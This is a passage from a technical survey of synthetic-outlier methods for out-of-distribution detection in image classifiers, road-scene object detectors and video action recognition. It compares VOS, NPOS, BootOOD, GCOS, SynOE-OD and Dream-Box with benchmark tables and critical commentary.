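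The cut-off in step 3 determines how far away the outliers are. Suppose there are only two features, and a cluster has a standard deviation of 1 in every direction. The fraction of Gaussian samples further than r from the centre is exp(−r²/2). Setting this equal to t/10,000 gives the approximate cut-off distance:

| Points kept, out of 10,000 | Distance from the centre |
|---|---|
| 1 | 4.3 |
| 10 | 3.7 |
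| 100 | 3.0 |
| 1,000 | 2.1 |

If the cluster instead has a standard deviation of 2 horizontally and 0.5 vertically, the boundary for t = 1 is an ellipse that reaches 8.6 units horizontally and 2.1 vertically.

The outliers look more isolated in two dimensions than they would in 128. Half of the samples in the round cluster lie within 1.2 standard deviations of the centre, so an outlier at 4.3 is 3.6 times as far out as a typical sample. In 128 dimensions, small deviations in each dimension add up, and a typical Gaussian sample is 11.3 standard deviations from the centre. The least likely of 10,000 samples is at about 14.0, only a quarter further out.

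Du and colleagues mainly tested VOS on an object detector trained to recognize the 20 kinds of object in PASCAL VOC, a set of everyday photographs. On unknown objects from another collection, COCO, the energy of an ordinary detector gave an AUROC of 83.7%, and VOS raised this to 88.7%. Outlier Exposure with real images reached 90.2%. Mean average precision (mAP), the usual accuracy measure for object detectors, was 48.9% with VOS and 48.7% without it. With CIFAR-10 as the known classes and six sets of far unknowns, VOS lowered FPR95 from 33.0% to 24.9%, while closed-set accuracy fell from 94.84% to 94.68%. FPR95 treats known samples as positive here and for the other methods below.

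Using Gaussian noise in feature space as outliers, without trying to place it near the clusters, gave an AUROC of 86.0% on COCO. This improvement over the ordinary detector was almost half as large as VOS's. Putting the outliers in a reject class gave an AUROC of 85.3% and an mAP of 47.0%, and worked less well than the energy loss.

Du and colleagues also varied the number and weight of the outliers, using known images with added noise as the unknowns. Keeping ten outliers per class instead of one lowered AUROC from 83.4% to 74.3%, but the extra outliers are also closer to the known data, so this doesn't show the effect of number alone. Weight had a clearer effect. Raising the weight, λ, from 0.1 to 0.15 cut AUROC to 77.5%. At 0.5, AUROC was 57.5% and mAP had fallen from 48.7% to 36.4%, so too much weight on synthetic outliers can harm the detector's main task as well as its rejection of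 unknowns.

### NPOS and Dream-OOD

*Non-Parametric Outlier Synthesis* (NPOS; Tao, Du and colleagues, 2023) drops the assumption that clusters are Gaussian. It finds the known samples whose k-th nearest neighbour is furthest away, with k set to a few hundred, and treats them as the edge of the data. It then scatters random points around each of these samples and keeps the point furthest from its own k-th nearest neighbour. NPOS also changes the classification loss so that samples gather closely around a central point for their class.

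With 100 ImageNet classes known, Tao and colleagues fine-tuned CLIP's image network and tested it on four sets of far unknowns. FPR95 was 5.8% with NPOS and 19.2% with VOS. The new classification loss accounts for part of this gap, because using it with VOS lowered FPR95 to 15.1%. NPOS with the ordinary loss had an FPR95 of 17.9%, so its way of choosing outliers worked well only with tight clusters. With all 1,000 ImageNet classes known, NPOS's lead over VOS with the new loss shrank to 3.4 percentage points (37.9% against 41.3%), and both had an AUROC of 91.2%. Closed-set accuracy stayed within about 0.2 percentage points of ordinary fine-tuning in both tests.

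In *Dream the Impossible* (2023), Du and other colleagues introduced Dream-OOD, which samples unlikely points in a feature space tied to the class names. Stable Diffusion, a model that generates images from text, then decodes each point into a photograph-like image. They made 1,000 images for each of 100 ImageNet classes. ImageNet has up to 1,300 training photographs per class, so the generated images made up a little over 40% of the combined pool. On photographs of scenes, Dream-OOD had an FPR95 of 39.9%, almost 20 points lower than NPOS.

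### BootOOD: shorter features between the classes

These early results come mostly from far unknowns, whereas *BootOOD*, by Wang, Qin and colleagues (2025), targets near ones. It relies on neural collapse, a pattern late in training in which each class's features gather tightly around their mean. The class means end up at nearly the same distance m from the overall centre and at equal angles to one another.

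BootOOD first trains an ordinary classifier until this pattern appears, which takes about 70 epochs on CIFAR-10 and 100 on a 200-class version of ImageNet. It then makes proxies by mixing the features of two samples from different classes, as PROSER does. If the samples lie exactly at their class means, with K classes and mixing proportion t, the mixture's distance from the centre is

m × √(1 − 2t(1 − t) × K/(K − 1))

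With ten classes, an equal mixture lies 0.67m from the centre and a 90–10 mixture 0.89m. Every mixture is closer to the centre than the known classes are. Wang, Qin and colleagues expect near unknowns to lie between the known classes too, so they train the network to keep proxies closer to the centre.

BootOOD adds a small "radius head". During training, it randomly assigns each mixture one of four target distances, all shorter than that of a typical known sample. One loss trains the head to predict the assigned target, and another moves the mixture towards that distance. A third loss discourages mixtures from pointing in the same direction as any class's weights. The classifier never has to label a mixture. After training, BootOOD discards the head and detects outliers by applying an existing score, such as MSP, to the classifier's outputs or features.

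The derivation and the published algorithm don't quite match. The algorithm rescales every mixture to length one before measuring its distance from the centre, which removes the shortening the formula describes. Wang, Qin and colleagues don't discuss the mismatch.

The table gives AUROC and closed-set accuracy from their comparison, which follows the OpenOOD benchmark.

| Known classes | Training and score | Near unknowns | Far unknowns | Accuracy |
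|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | No proxies, MSP | 87.7 | 91.0 | 95.2 |
| CIFAR-10 | VOS | 86.7 | 90.8 | 95.0 |
| CIFAR-10 | NPOS | 87.3 | 91.8 | – |
| CIFAR-10 | BootOOD, feature length | 92.4 | 96.3 | 95.1 |
| CIFAR-10 | Outlier Exposure | 94.1 | 95.7 | 94.2 |
| ImageNet, 200 classes | No proxies, MSP | 83.3 | 90.1 | 86.4 |
| ImageNet, 200 classes | NPOS | 79.3 | 94.4 | – |
| ImageNet, 200 classes | BootOOD, MSP | 84.2 | 89.3 | 86.6 |

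On ImageNet, NPOS improves detection of far unknowns by four points but worsens detection of near ones by the same amount. BootOOD improves near detection and worsens far detection, each by only about one point. The comparison also includes VOS on ImageNet, but its closed-set accuracy was 49.7%, so that training run probably failed.

With CIFAR-100 as the known classes, BootOOD reached an AUROC of 83.1% on near unknowns and raised closed-set accuracy from 77.2% to 78.9%. Wang, Qin and colleagues say it beats every method in this test that trains on real outliers. This looks doubtful, because Zhang and colleagues report an AUROC of 88.3% for Outlier Exposure.

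BootOOD also uses a different score on each dataset: the length of the feature vector on CIFAR-10, the entropy of the outputs on CIFAR-100 and MSP on ImageNet. Wang, Qin and colleagues say they chose the best score using validation images of known classes only, but those images can't be used to measure how well a score detects unknowns. Using MSP on all three datasets makes the comparison fairer, and BootOOD then improves detection of near unknowns by about 1.5 points on CIFAR-10, 2 on CIFAR-100 (compared with Zhang and colleagues' baseline) and 0.8 on ImageNet.

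On CIFAR-100, BootOOD's AUROC and accuracy both fell when the weight of the proxy loss was changed from its default of 0.1. At 0.05, AUROC fell by 0.3% and accuracy by 0.8%. At 0.5, they fell by 1.3% and 1.4%. These drops are much smaller than VOS's at the same weight, perhaps because BootOOD doesn't train the classifier's outputs to reject anything. Removing the two distance losses lowered AUROC by 4.2%. The experiments didn't vary the number of mixtures.

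### Geometrically Constrained Outlier Synthesis

In *Geometrically Constrained Outlier Synthesis* (GCOS), Karzanov and Detyniecki (2026) look for outliers outside the clusters instead of between them, and set both a minimum and a maximum distance.

For each class, GCOS applies principal component analysis to the features and discards the highest-variance directions, which together account for 90% of the variance. It keeps the remaining directions, along which known samples hardly differ. It then moves from the class mean μ to the point μ + αv, where v is one of the remaining directions or an average of several.

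To choose α, GCOS sets aside some known samples for calibration and computes their Mahalanobis distances at the start of each epoch. A binary search finds the α at which the new point's distance matches the 95th percentile of these distances, and another α for the 99th. GCOS then picks a random value between the two. A closer point might be impossible to separate from real samples, and a more distant one would be so easy to separate that the network would learn little from it. The final loss is meant to give outliers a higher energy than known samples by a margin that adapts to each batch.

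By definition, 5% of the calibration samples lie beyond the inner limit and 1% beyond the outer one, so distance alone doesn't make these outliers unusual. For a perfectly Gaussian cluster with 128 features, the limits would be about 12.5 and 13.0, closer to the center than VOS's 14.0. Their direction can be unusual, because a GCOS outlier can deviate by all 12.5 standard deviations in a single direction, whereas a known sample at that distance typically deviates by about one in each of 128 directions.

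Karzanov and Detyniecki consider near unknowns the more important test and use four datasets for it. The table gives AUROC.

| Training | Coloured digits | Dog breeds | Defective objects | Eye diseases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No proxies, energy | 85.6 | 88.4 | 94.9 | 69.7 |
| VOS | 94.7 | 99.3 | 80.4 | 70.5 |
| Dream-OOD | 96.0 | 79.0 | 94.7 | 73.4 |
| GCOS, main result | 99.5 | 99.6 | 95.6 | 79.2 |
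| GCOS, average of five runs | 92.9 | 97.4 | 98.7 | 76.6 |

In the main results, GCOS has the highest average of all the methods, 93.5%, followed by NCIS, a later variant of Dream-OOD, at 92.0%. Over five runs, however, GCOS averages 91.4%, slightly below NCIS, and is behind VOS on digits and dogs. The main result and the five-run average differ more at a fixed threshold, where FPR95 for dogs is 0% in the main result but averages 24% over the five runs. The other methods have no repeated runs in this comparison, so their results may be just as variable.

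Only two of these tests, those on dog breeds and eye diseases, involve new classes. The unknown digits are known digits in new colours, and the defective objects belong to known categories. The dog test is a proper test of near unknowns, with ten known breeds, including the husky, and five unknown ones, including the malamute. But its baselines look odd, because without proxies, scoring by energy gives an AUROC of 88.4% and scoring by the highest logit only 58.4%. With ten classes, the negative energy exceeds the highest logit by at most log 10, or 2.3, so the two scores usually perform similarly. The eye-disease test takes its known and unknown images from different collections, so some of the detection may depend on how the photographs were made.

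GCOS also has results on the usual benchmarks. Karzanov and Detyniecki present all of these as tests on far unknowns, but CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 are near unknowns for each other. Separating them gives these AUROCs:

| Known classes | Unknowns | VOS | GCOS |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 (near) | 87.1 | 82.5 |
| CIFAR-10 | Three far sets | 92.0 | 93.5 |
| CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10 (near) | 76.5 | 72.5 |
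| CIFAR-100 | Three far sets | 82.2 | 80.5 |
| ImageNet, 100 classes | Four far sets | 94.1 | 94.3 |

GCOS is about four points worse than VOS on both near tests, so its advantage on near unknowns depends on the dataset. Among tests with new classes, that advantage is clearest for eye disease.

In an ablation, Karzanov and Detyniecki combined GCOS outliers with VOS's loss. AUROC for eye diseases was 80.1%, compared with 70.5% for VOS outliers with the same loss, so the placement of the outliers seems to account for the whole gain there. On dogs, the two kinds of outliers performed almost equally (99.4% for GCOS against 99.3% for VOS), and on digits, GCOS outliers did slightly worse (93.2% against 94.7%).

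They also varied the number of outliers per class, found no clear trend, and infer that quality and diversity may matter more than the total. Raising the variance threshold from 90% towards 99% hurt performance because it left too few directions to choose from. They don't report closed-set accuracy for the image classifiers. For the PASCAL VOC object detector, mAP was 48.8%, almost the same as with VOS.

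GCOS generates outliers quickly when there are few classes but slows down as classes are added, taking 36 milliseconds per batch with ten classes and 3.8 seconds with 1,000.

### Outliers that overlap the known classes

All these methods risk placing an outlier where real samples of a known class belong, which would train the network to both accept and reject the same features. Karzanov and Detyniecki object that the outliers VOS generates may fall among known samples or in irrelevant regions if the feature space doesn't separate normal and abnormal inputs well.

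NPOS can also produce outliers that lie within the training samples, according to *OVOR* (2024), a paper that uses NPOS to train classifiers on new classes over time. For example, the known sample with the most distant neighbours might be a husky photographed from above. NPOS would scatter outliers around it, and the network would learn to reject other huskies photographed from that angle. *OVOR* adds that such outliers have energies very far from the intended threshold, so a few of them could have a large effect on training.

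Experiments by Du and colleagues suggest that outliers overlapping the known data can make a detector much worse. When they made outliers by adding noise to the features of known objects, AUROC on COCO was 68.0%, compared with 83.7% for the detector trained without outliers. When they instead used image regions that the detector had marked as containing no known object, AUROC was between 63% and 77%. They attribute these lower scores to the regions' similarity to the known data.

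The methods use different ways to limit overlap between the outliers and the known classes. Du and colleagues keep only the least likely sample per class and start using outliers two thirds of the way through training, when the clusters are more distinct. Starting at iteration 2,000 instead of 12,000 lowered AUROC from 83.4% to 78.6%. Tao and colleagues keep the most isolated candidates. They acknowledge that scattering the points too widely can cause severe overlap, but found that performance changed little over a moderate range of spreads. GCOS uses a minimum distance.

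BootOOD has no filter, but neural collapse gives it some protection against the problem Koch and colleagues found, where a mixture of two classes lands on a third. With ten equally spaced class means, each a distance m from their common center, an equal mixture of two means lies 0.75m from each parent and 1.29m from every other class mean. It can't land on a third class unless the real features differ greatly from this pattern.

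### Directions the network doesn't represent

A network trained on ten dog breeds learns features that distinguish those breeds. If it gives a malamute, an unknown breed, the same feature vector as a husky, no outlier in that space can help it tell them apart, wherever the outlier is placed.

Training on the outliers does not directly improve the network's features either. VOS and NPOS insert each outlier after the layers that process the image, so its loss adjusts only the layers that follow, and the earlier layers still learn only from images of known classes. A real photograph of a malamute or a wolf would pass through the whole network and could train it to detect a new detail. BootOOD's losses do reach the earlier layers, but only through photographs of known classes.

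Du and colleagues argue for sampling outliers in feature space because it has far fewer dimensions than an image and avoids having to train a generator, which is difficult. In their comparison, outliers from a GAN gave an AUROC of 83.7%, no better than using none, and mixtures of pixels gave at most 64.0%. They also found that the last feature layer worked slightly better than the one before it, which they attribute to its more discriminative features.

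Another option is to start with a network that can represent more variety. Tao and colleagues found that using a larger version of CLIP reduced NPOS's FPR95 from 5.8% to 4.7%, which they attribute to its better features. However, some of the variety then comes from CLIP's pretraining data rather than the outliers.

Dream-OOD addresses the problem more directly, since its pictures pass through every layer. The Dream-OOD paper also argues that people can inspect the pictures and that they are more likely to resemble natural images. But in Karzanov and Detyniecki's dog test, Dream-OOD did nine points worse than training without proxies.

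The two newest methods rely on conflicting expectations about where unknowns will fall. Wang, Qin and colleagues expect near unknowns to fall between the known classes and closer to the centre. Karzanov and Detyniecki think outliers between classes interfere with the boundary between them, so they place theirs on the far sides of the clusters.

The evidence is inconsistent for the assumption behind BootOOD, that unknown images have shorter feature vectors than known ones. Wang, Qin and colleagues plotted the features of a trained CIFAR-100 classifier and reported that unknown images did have shorter vectors, with little overlap. But when they used vector length as the detection score on the same known classes, the AUROC for near unknowns was 43.1%, worse than guessing.

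## Unfamiliar objects painted into street scenes

An object detector may mistake an unknown object for a known one, such as a sheep on the road for a pedestrian, or it may draw no box around the object. VOS, which trains a detector on outliers from its feature space, addresses only the first problem because it scores boxes that the detector has already drawn.

### Why a detector treats a sheep as background

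A detector examines far more regions of an image than there are objects in it. In training, a region that matches a labelled box gets that box's class as its target, and every other region gets "background". According to *Expanding Low-Density Latent Regions for Open-Set Object Detection* (2022), training images also contain unlabelled unknown objects. A region showing an unlabelled dog on the pavement therefore gets the same target as one showing bare asphalt. *FindMeIfYouCan* (Montoya, Gomez-Villa and colleagues, 2025) describes the detector as learning to locate the known classes and ignore everything else.

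The background output is in effect a reject class with a very large number of proxies. Assigning the sheep to background correctly avoids calling it a car, but the detector then draws no box and gives the vehicle no signal to brake. Detectors trained with a background class can also still give unknown objects a known label. *Towards Open World Object Detection* (2021) cites earlier tests in which they often did so with high confidence.

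Which error is more likely depends on the object. Montoya and colleagues found that detectors locate near unknowns more easily than far ones but more often confuse them with known classes. Animals and lost cargo on a road are mostly far unknowns, so the bigger concern is that detectors will overlook them.

The usual test for VOS can't measure this. Du and colleagues trained it on driving scenes from BDD100K and used everyday photographs from COCO and OpenImages as unknowns. VOS raised AUROC over an ordinary detector's energy score from 77.5% to 86.9% on COCO and from 79.6% to 88.5% on OpenImages, while mAP on the known classes hardly changed (31.2% and 31.3%). But when Montoya and colleagues ran the VOS detector on these photographs, it drew no box in 40% of the COCO images and 54% of the OpenImages ones. AUROC leaves those images out, so missing every object in them doesn't lower the detector's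 score. They also found people, who belong to a known class, in images that were supposed to contain only unknown objects.

One remedy is to use the unlabelled objects already in the training images. Fontanel, Tarantino and colleagues (2022), in *Detecting the unknown in Object Detection*, search the background for likely objects, give them provisional labels and train an extra "unknown" class on them. *UADet* (2024) warns that such methods can mistake a patch of grass or part of an object for a whole unknown object. Ordinary street photographs are also unlikely to contain many sheep or sofas, so the alternative is to add such objects to the pictures.

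### Pasting objects into road scenes

In *Dense open-set recognition based on training with noisy negative images*, Bevandić, Krešo and colleagues (2021) used stand-in samples for semantic segmentation, which assigns a class to every pixel. They cut objects out of about 545,000 ImageNet photographs along their bounding boxes, shrank them and pasted them at random places in road scenes. The network learned to mark the pasted pixels as outliers.

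They tested it on road scenes mixed with whole photographs of other places, and on road scenes with animals pasted in. The first two numeric columns below give average precision (AP), the area under the precision-recall curve. The last column gives mIoU, the overlap between predicted and true areas divided by their combined area, averaged over the known classes.

| Training | Whole foreign images | Pasted animals | Known classes, mIoU |
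|---|---|---|---|
| No proxies, MSP | 55.6 | 5.0 | 50.6 |
| Separate outlier output, whole images only | 98.9 | 3.5 | 46.3 |
| Separate outlier output, pasted objects | 99.3 | 34.9 | 47.9 |
| Uniform outputs, pasted objects | 99.5 | 33.8 | 47.8 |
| Extra class, pasted objects | 98.9 | 25.6 | 46.2 |
| One yes-or-no output per class, pasted objects | 98.8 | 49.1 | 43.4 |

A network trained on whole foreign images recognised other foreign images almost perfectly but missed a foreign animal in a road scene. The context in which stand-in samples appear therefore matters, as well as their content. With pasted objects, the extra class was the weakest of the four methods, though it trailed the separate outlier output and uniform outputs by less than two standard deviations.

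A network trained only to find outliers scored just 15.0% on the pasted animals, so sharing features with the segmentation task helped greatly. Every network trained on both tasks with proxies lost some accuracy on the known classes.

Because the test animals were pasted in too, the network could have relied partly on the edges of the patches. A test set of real obstacles on real roads avoids this problem. On that set, AP was 7.8% for MSP without proxies and 25.4% for the separate outlier output with patches of a fixed size. When Bevandić and colleagues varied the patch size from 0.1% to 10% of the image, without adding source images, AP rose by 11.5 points to 36.9%, and segmentation accuracy barely changed.

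### From a list of words to labelled boxes

SynOE-OD, the method that Ilyas and colleagues published in March 2026 and later revised, paints the objects instead of pasting them, so that they blend into the scene. Its training data comes from NuImages, a set of street photographs, and the pipeline works as follows:

1. ChatGPT lists objects that would seem unusual in a street. The 90 types are mainly animals and household items, such as penguins, flamingos, sofas and vacuum cleaners.
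2. The program picks a known object at random, or an area of free space, and crops the image around it. The crop is larger than the object, which gives the image generator some surroundings to match.
3. Stable Diffusion paints a random type from the list into the crop, and the program puts the crop back. When an image gets several outliers, their centres are at least 512 pixels apart.
4. GroundingDINO, a detector that looks for whatever a text prompt names, searches the crop for the new object and draws a tighter box around it.
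5. A detector, already trained on other data, trains further on the edited images, with one extra class for all 90 types.

Stable Diffusion doesn't always follow the prompt. When asked to replace a car with a penguin, it may paint another car. The program therefore gives GroundingDINO both names to look for. If GroundingDINO finds a car, the box keeps the label "car", and if it finds nothing, the program deletes the box. As a side effect, objects too strange for GroundingDINO to recognise by name never become proxies.

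### The share experiment

Ilyas and colleagues always trained on 10,702 images but varied how many were edited, replacing the rest with the original photographs. They used DINO-DETR, a detector with a fixed list of classes, built on a mid-sized image network (ResNet-50).

Three test sets contain real unknown objects. In *OoDIS*, Nekrasov, Zhou and colleagues (2024) drew a box around each object in two of them. RoadObstacle has 412 test images with mostly small objects that people placed on the road, and RoadAnomaly has 100 images from the web, with animals and other objects anywhere in the picture. LostAndFound shows lost cargo and similar hazards on German roads.

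The measure is again AP, this time computed over boxes. A predicted box is correct if the area it shares with the true box, divided by the area the two boxes cover together, reaches a threshold. The reported AP is the average over ten thresholds from 50% to 95%. Missed objects lower AP because they lower recall. For the known classes, the figure is the mean AP on other NuImages photographs.

| Edited images kept | Reported share of boxes | Known classes | RoadObstacle | RoadAnomaly | LostAndFound |
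|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 40.4 | 12.0 | 2.4 | 5.2 |
| 25% | 3.3% | 40.0 | 46.4 | 26.1 | 29.9 |
| 50% | 6.5% | 39.9 | 48.2 | 26.2 | 30.4 |
| 70% | 9.2% | 39.2 | 48.1 | 25.5 | 31.0 |
| 100% | 13.2% | 38.7 | 48.7 | 26.0 | 32.2 |

Dividing the gain on each test set by the loss on the known classes gives the exchange rate at each step:

| Step | Points lost on known classes | RoadObstacle, gain per point lost | RoadAnomaly, gain per point lost | LostAndFound, gain per point lost |
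|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% to 25% | 0.4 | 86 | 59 | 62 |
| 25% to 50% | 0.1 | 18 | 1 | 5 |
| 50% to 70% | 0.7 | −0.1 | −1.0 | 0.9 |
| 70% to 100% | 0.5 | 1.2 | 1.0 | 2.4 |

The first quarter of the edited images provides nearly all the benefit. Increasing the share from a quarter to the full set lowers the detector's score on known classes by 1.3 points and raises it by 2.3 on both RoadObstacle and LostAndFound, with no gain on RoadAnomaly. The best share therefore depends on how a user weighs errors on known classes against errors on unfamiliar objects, but only within a narrow range.

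The individual ratios are much less certain than this overall pattern because they divide by very small drops in the known-class score. Elsewhere in the paper, the same kind of detector without outliers scores 40.8% on the known classes instead of 40.4%. That difference is as large as the drop at the first step, so the true drop could be zero or twice as large.

The plateau is roughly what we would expect from the ideal solution for a reject class, since the share of outliers doesn't change how the reject output ranks inputs, and AP depends only on the ranking of the boxes. However, the sweep can't separate the effect of the outliers' share from that of their number, because both grow together. A quarter of the full set is about 3,900 outliers, or about 43 for each of the 90 types, so the variety of types probably stays the same throughout. The sweep also has no points between zero and a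 quarter, where almost all of the curve's rise occurs, so a much smaller set might do nearly as well.

The reported shares don't match the paper's own counts, though the conclusion is the same either way. The full set has 15,604 outliers among 97,801 boxes, which is 16.0%, not 13.2%. A share of 13.2% would need about 12,900 outliers, which is close to the 12,863 left in a separate experiment that removed 20 object types. But the results in the 100% row are almost identical to those for the full set, so the detector probably trained on all 15,604 and the percentages are probably wrong. Ilyas and colleagues don't explain the difference. The four shares are in the right proportion to one another, so if the last one is really 16.0%, the 25% row corresponds to about 4.0%.

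The first version of the paper has a similar sweep with about 10,000 images, which also shows the early jump. With a quarter of the images edited, AP on RoadObstacle rose from 13.0% to 49.0%, and the known classes stayed at 39.0%. Editing all the images left RoadObstacle at 49.0% but lowered RoadAnomaly from 25.0% to 22.0% and the known classes to 34.2%. These drops are much larger than in the revised version. They may come partly from the training images, because the edited ones included Cityscapes photographs, while the known classes were tested only on NuImages.

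The detector in that earlier sweep had already trained on COCO, which has labelled boxes for sheep, cows, dogs and many household objects. Such a detector may need only a few thousand examples because it can already find these things and only has to learn a new label for them. The first version reports 37.0% on RoadObstacle, 12.0% on RoadAnomaly and 13.6% on LostAndFound without COCO training, and 49.0%, 22.0% and 28.0% with it. The runs may differ in other settings, but a detector with less prior training will probably need more outliers.

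### Which known classes lose precision

The average drop in performance hides large differences between the known classes. The table compares a detector trained on the full set of outliers with one trained on the original images.

| Class | Points lost | All outliers | No outliers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bicycle | 3.5 | 32.3 | 35.8 |
| Trailer | 3.2 | 13.4 | 16.6 |
| Motorcycle | 2.4 | 44.9 | 47.3 |
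| Truck | 2.2 | 40.6 | 42.8 |
| Car | 1.2 | 57.1 | 58.3 |
| Pedestrian | 0.9 | 41.4 | 42.3 |
| Bus | 0.7 | 41.7 | 42.4 |
| Mean | 2.0 | 38.8 | 40.8 |

Painting a penguin over a bicycle adds an outlier but also removes a bicycle, and each removed example matters more for a rare class. Motorcycles, bicycles and trailers, which are rare in NuImages, account for about two thirds of the total loss. Buses are also rare, but the program never replaced any, and they had the smallest loss. This suggests that most of the loss comes from the missing examples rather than from competition with the extra class. If so, painting the outliers only over cars or onto empty road should avoid much of it.

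The order of training also affects how much precision on known classes is lost. In the first version, Ilyas and colleagues trained GroundingDINO itself on the edited images. When they first trained it on the known classes alone and added the outliers afterwards, precision on known classes was 53.7% instead of 47.5%, close to the 54.5% without any outliers. They call the resulting outlier detection slightly less effective, which fits RoadObstacle, where AP fell from 50.4% to 47.2%, but understates the drop on LostAndFound, from 31.0% to 20.6%. On RoadAnomaly, AP rose by a point.

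### Wrong labels and loose boxes

Generated proxies can contain known classes by mistake, as a pool of web images can. GroundingDINO found 1,307 cases in which Stable Diffusion had painted a car instead of something unusual. If these had stayed in the outlier class of the full set, they would have made up about 8% of it. Relabelling them as cars raised AP for cars from 51.0% to 54.7%. This 3.7-point gain is three times the drop in car AP under the final method.

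Loose boxes mainly harm the outlier class. Suppose a predicted box has the right size but sits a fifth of its width too far to the left. The overlap is then 80% of the box's area and the combined area is 120%, a ratio of 67%, so the box passes only four of the ten thresholds. A detector that learns from boxes drawn for the original car will make errors like this on the smaller penguin inside. Without the tighter boxes, AP for outliers fell significantly, while precision on the known classes was 33.7%, compared with 34.5% with them.

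The automatic check misses some errors. For the first version, Ilyas and colleagues compared GroundingDINO's label with the original prompt for all 14,755 painted objects. The two disagreed for 1,368 objects, and 341 outliers had a known label, usually truck or trailer. The researchers attribute the lower precision on those two classes to these errors, which would be a second cause besides the replaced objects.

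### Removing the object types that occur in the tests

ChatGPT produced its list without reference to the test sets, but 20 of the 90 types also appear in them. Detecting those types would be ordinary supervised learning rather than transfer, so Ilyas and colleagues removed the painted objects of these 20 types from the training images and retrained. For comparison, they also removed 20 types that appear in none of the test sets, such as lamps and printers.

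| Detector | Outlier types | RoadObstacle | RoadAnomaly | LostAndFound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINO-DETR | All 90 | 48.7 | 26.0 | 32.0 |
| DINO-DETR | Without 20 types found in the tests | 47.2 | 25.8 | 30.5 |
| DINO-DETR | Without 20 other types | 48.3 | 25.9 | 31.5 |
| GroundingDINO | All 90 | 54.3 | 29.3 | 29.2 |
| GroundingDINO | Without 20 types found in the tests | – | 28.4 | 25.6 |
| GroundingDINO | Without 20 other types | – | 27.7 | 25.1 |

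For DINO-DETR, removing the shared types lowers the score by at most 1.5 points, about one point more than removing unrelated ones. For GroundingDINO, removing the unrelated types lowers the score slightly more. Familiarity with the test objects therefore explains very little of the improvement over a detector trained without outliers, which scores 12.0% on RoadObstacle. Ilyas and colleagues attribute the remaining drops to reduced diversity, but both removals also cut the number of outliers by about 18%.

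This is good evidence of transfer from the painted objects, with two reservations. When one type is removed, a close relative may remain, as the original list includes both sheep and goats. The detectors' pretraining data also probably included real examples of many of these objects, so they aren't new to the network in the way that the unknown classes in the ImageNet tests were.

The surroundings in the training images also need to resemble those in the test images. Cityscapes comes from the same country as LostAndFound and uses the same camera setup. Adding edited Cityscapes images raised AP on LostAndFound by 4.3 points for GroundingDINO and by 3.3 for DINO-DETR with a larger image network, but lowered it by 1.3 for DINO-DETR with a mid-sized network. AP on RoadObstacle and RoadAnomaly hardly changed.

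### VOS and text prompts on the same streets

VOS never trains the detector to draw a box around anything except the known objects. Nekrasov and colleagues report that GroundingDINO clearly outperforms VOS on unusual objects in street scenes. SynOE-OD in turn improves on GroundingDINO with text prompts alone:

| Method | RoadObstacle | RoadAnomaly | LostAndFound | Known classes | Known classes, no outliers |
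|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GroundingDINO, prompts only | 48.3 | 19.5 | 26.4 | – | – |
| SynOE-OD, DINO-DETR | 48.7 | 26.0 | 32.0 | 38.8 | 40.4 |
| SynOE-OD, DINO-DETR with larger network | 56.5 | 24.5 | 27.0 | 49.1 | 50.8 |
| SynOE-OD, GroundingDINO | 54.3 | 29.3 | 29.2 | 45.8 | 47.2 |

Ilyas and colleagues conclude that methods which only score boxes can't recover objects the detector has missed. In the first version of their paper, GroundingDINO's AP on RoadObstacle was only 11.9% after ordinary training on the known classes of NuImages. In the revised version, prompts alone gave 48.3%. Even if the two versions used somewhat different setups, a gap this large suggests that training on street scenes made the detector miss objects it could previously find.

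GroundingDINO also needs a name for the extra class. Calling it "anomaly" instead of "OOD" raised AP on RoadAnomaly from 21.4% to 26.9% but lowered it on LostAndFound from 27.4% to 25.7%. The text network represents "anomaly" similarly to "obstacle" but has no useful representation of "OOD".

### Does an extra class generalise?

A year before SynOE-OD, *Dream-Box* (Isaac-Medina and Breckon, 2025) also used Stable Diffusion to paint outliers over known objects. Isaac-Medina and Breckon decided against an extra class because they doubted it would generalise to real unknown objects, which might look quite different from the generated ones. They trained the detector with VOS's energy loss instead. They also trained the region-proposal stage to treat the painted outliers as objects, which should make it overlook fewer objects.

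On VOS's main test, which treats PASCAL VOC classes as known and COCO objects as unknown, Dream-Box's best AUROC was 80.4%, below both VOS (88.7%) and an ordinary detector's energy score (83.7%). However, AUROC doesn't count objects the detector overlooks, so it wouldn't reflect any improvement in finding them.

The painted objects may be part of the problem. Dream-Box either prompts for strange versions of the known class, such as a transparent or floating car, or adds random noise to the numerical representation of the class name. With little noise, the results still looked like the known class, and with a lot, they no longer looked like objects. Even at the best setting, some of the altered buses were still recognizable as buses. SynOE-OD would have restored the original label to those boxes, and its results for cars show how harmful such mistakes can be. Dream-Box also used a loss weight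 of 10, a hundred times VOS's, but its loss has a different form, so the two weights aren't directly comparable.

SynOE-OD's results resolve their doubt for objects that differ clearly from the known classes, because its extra class still detects real obstacles after the matching types are removed from the training data. But neither paper tests both methods on the same painted objects, so the evidence doesn't show that an extra class is better than an energy loss. The extra class was the weakest choice in Bevandić and colleagues' experiment, which used the same proxies for every method.

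Unknown objects that resemble the known classes also remain untested. Nekrasov and colleagues describe the objects in their benchmark as remote from ordinary street scenes. A forklift or a rickshaw has wheels, metal and a driver, as some known classes do, and training with a list of mostly animals and furniture may do little to help the detector distinguish such vehicles from cars and motorcycles.

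## Atypical videos: the variety of proxies at a fixed number

When Ilyas and colleagues removed 20 of their 90 types of painted object, they also lost about 18% of their outliers, so the experiment couldn't separate the effect of variety from that of number. In *What Can We Learn from Harry Potter?*, Sun, Huang and colleagues (2025) kept the number of proxies fixed and varied their content. Their classifier recognises human actions in video, and its proxies include film trailers, cartoons and videos of accidents.

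The known classes come from UCF101, a collection of short clips of 101 actions such as surfing and playing the cello. Sun and colleagues trained a network on these clips alone for 100 epochs, then fine-tuned copies of it with Outlier Exposure, using a different set of proxies for each copy. Every set had as many proxies as there were known samples, so ρ was always one half.

They also assembled 7,818 clips of what they call atypical video, with an average length of 5.7 seconds:

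| Type | Clips | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Accidents | 2,835 | Oops, a collection of unintentional actions |
| Science fiction | 1,119 | Film trailers |
| Abnormal events | 1,103 | Three anomaly-detection datasets, mostly surveillance video |
| Animation | 1,058 | Film trailers |
| Synthetic people | 1,024 | Surreal, a collection of computer-rendered humans |
| Theatre | 679 | Stage performances on YouTube |

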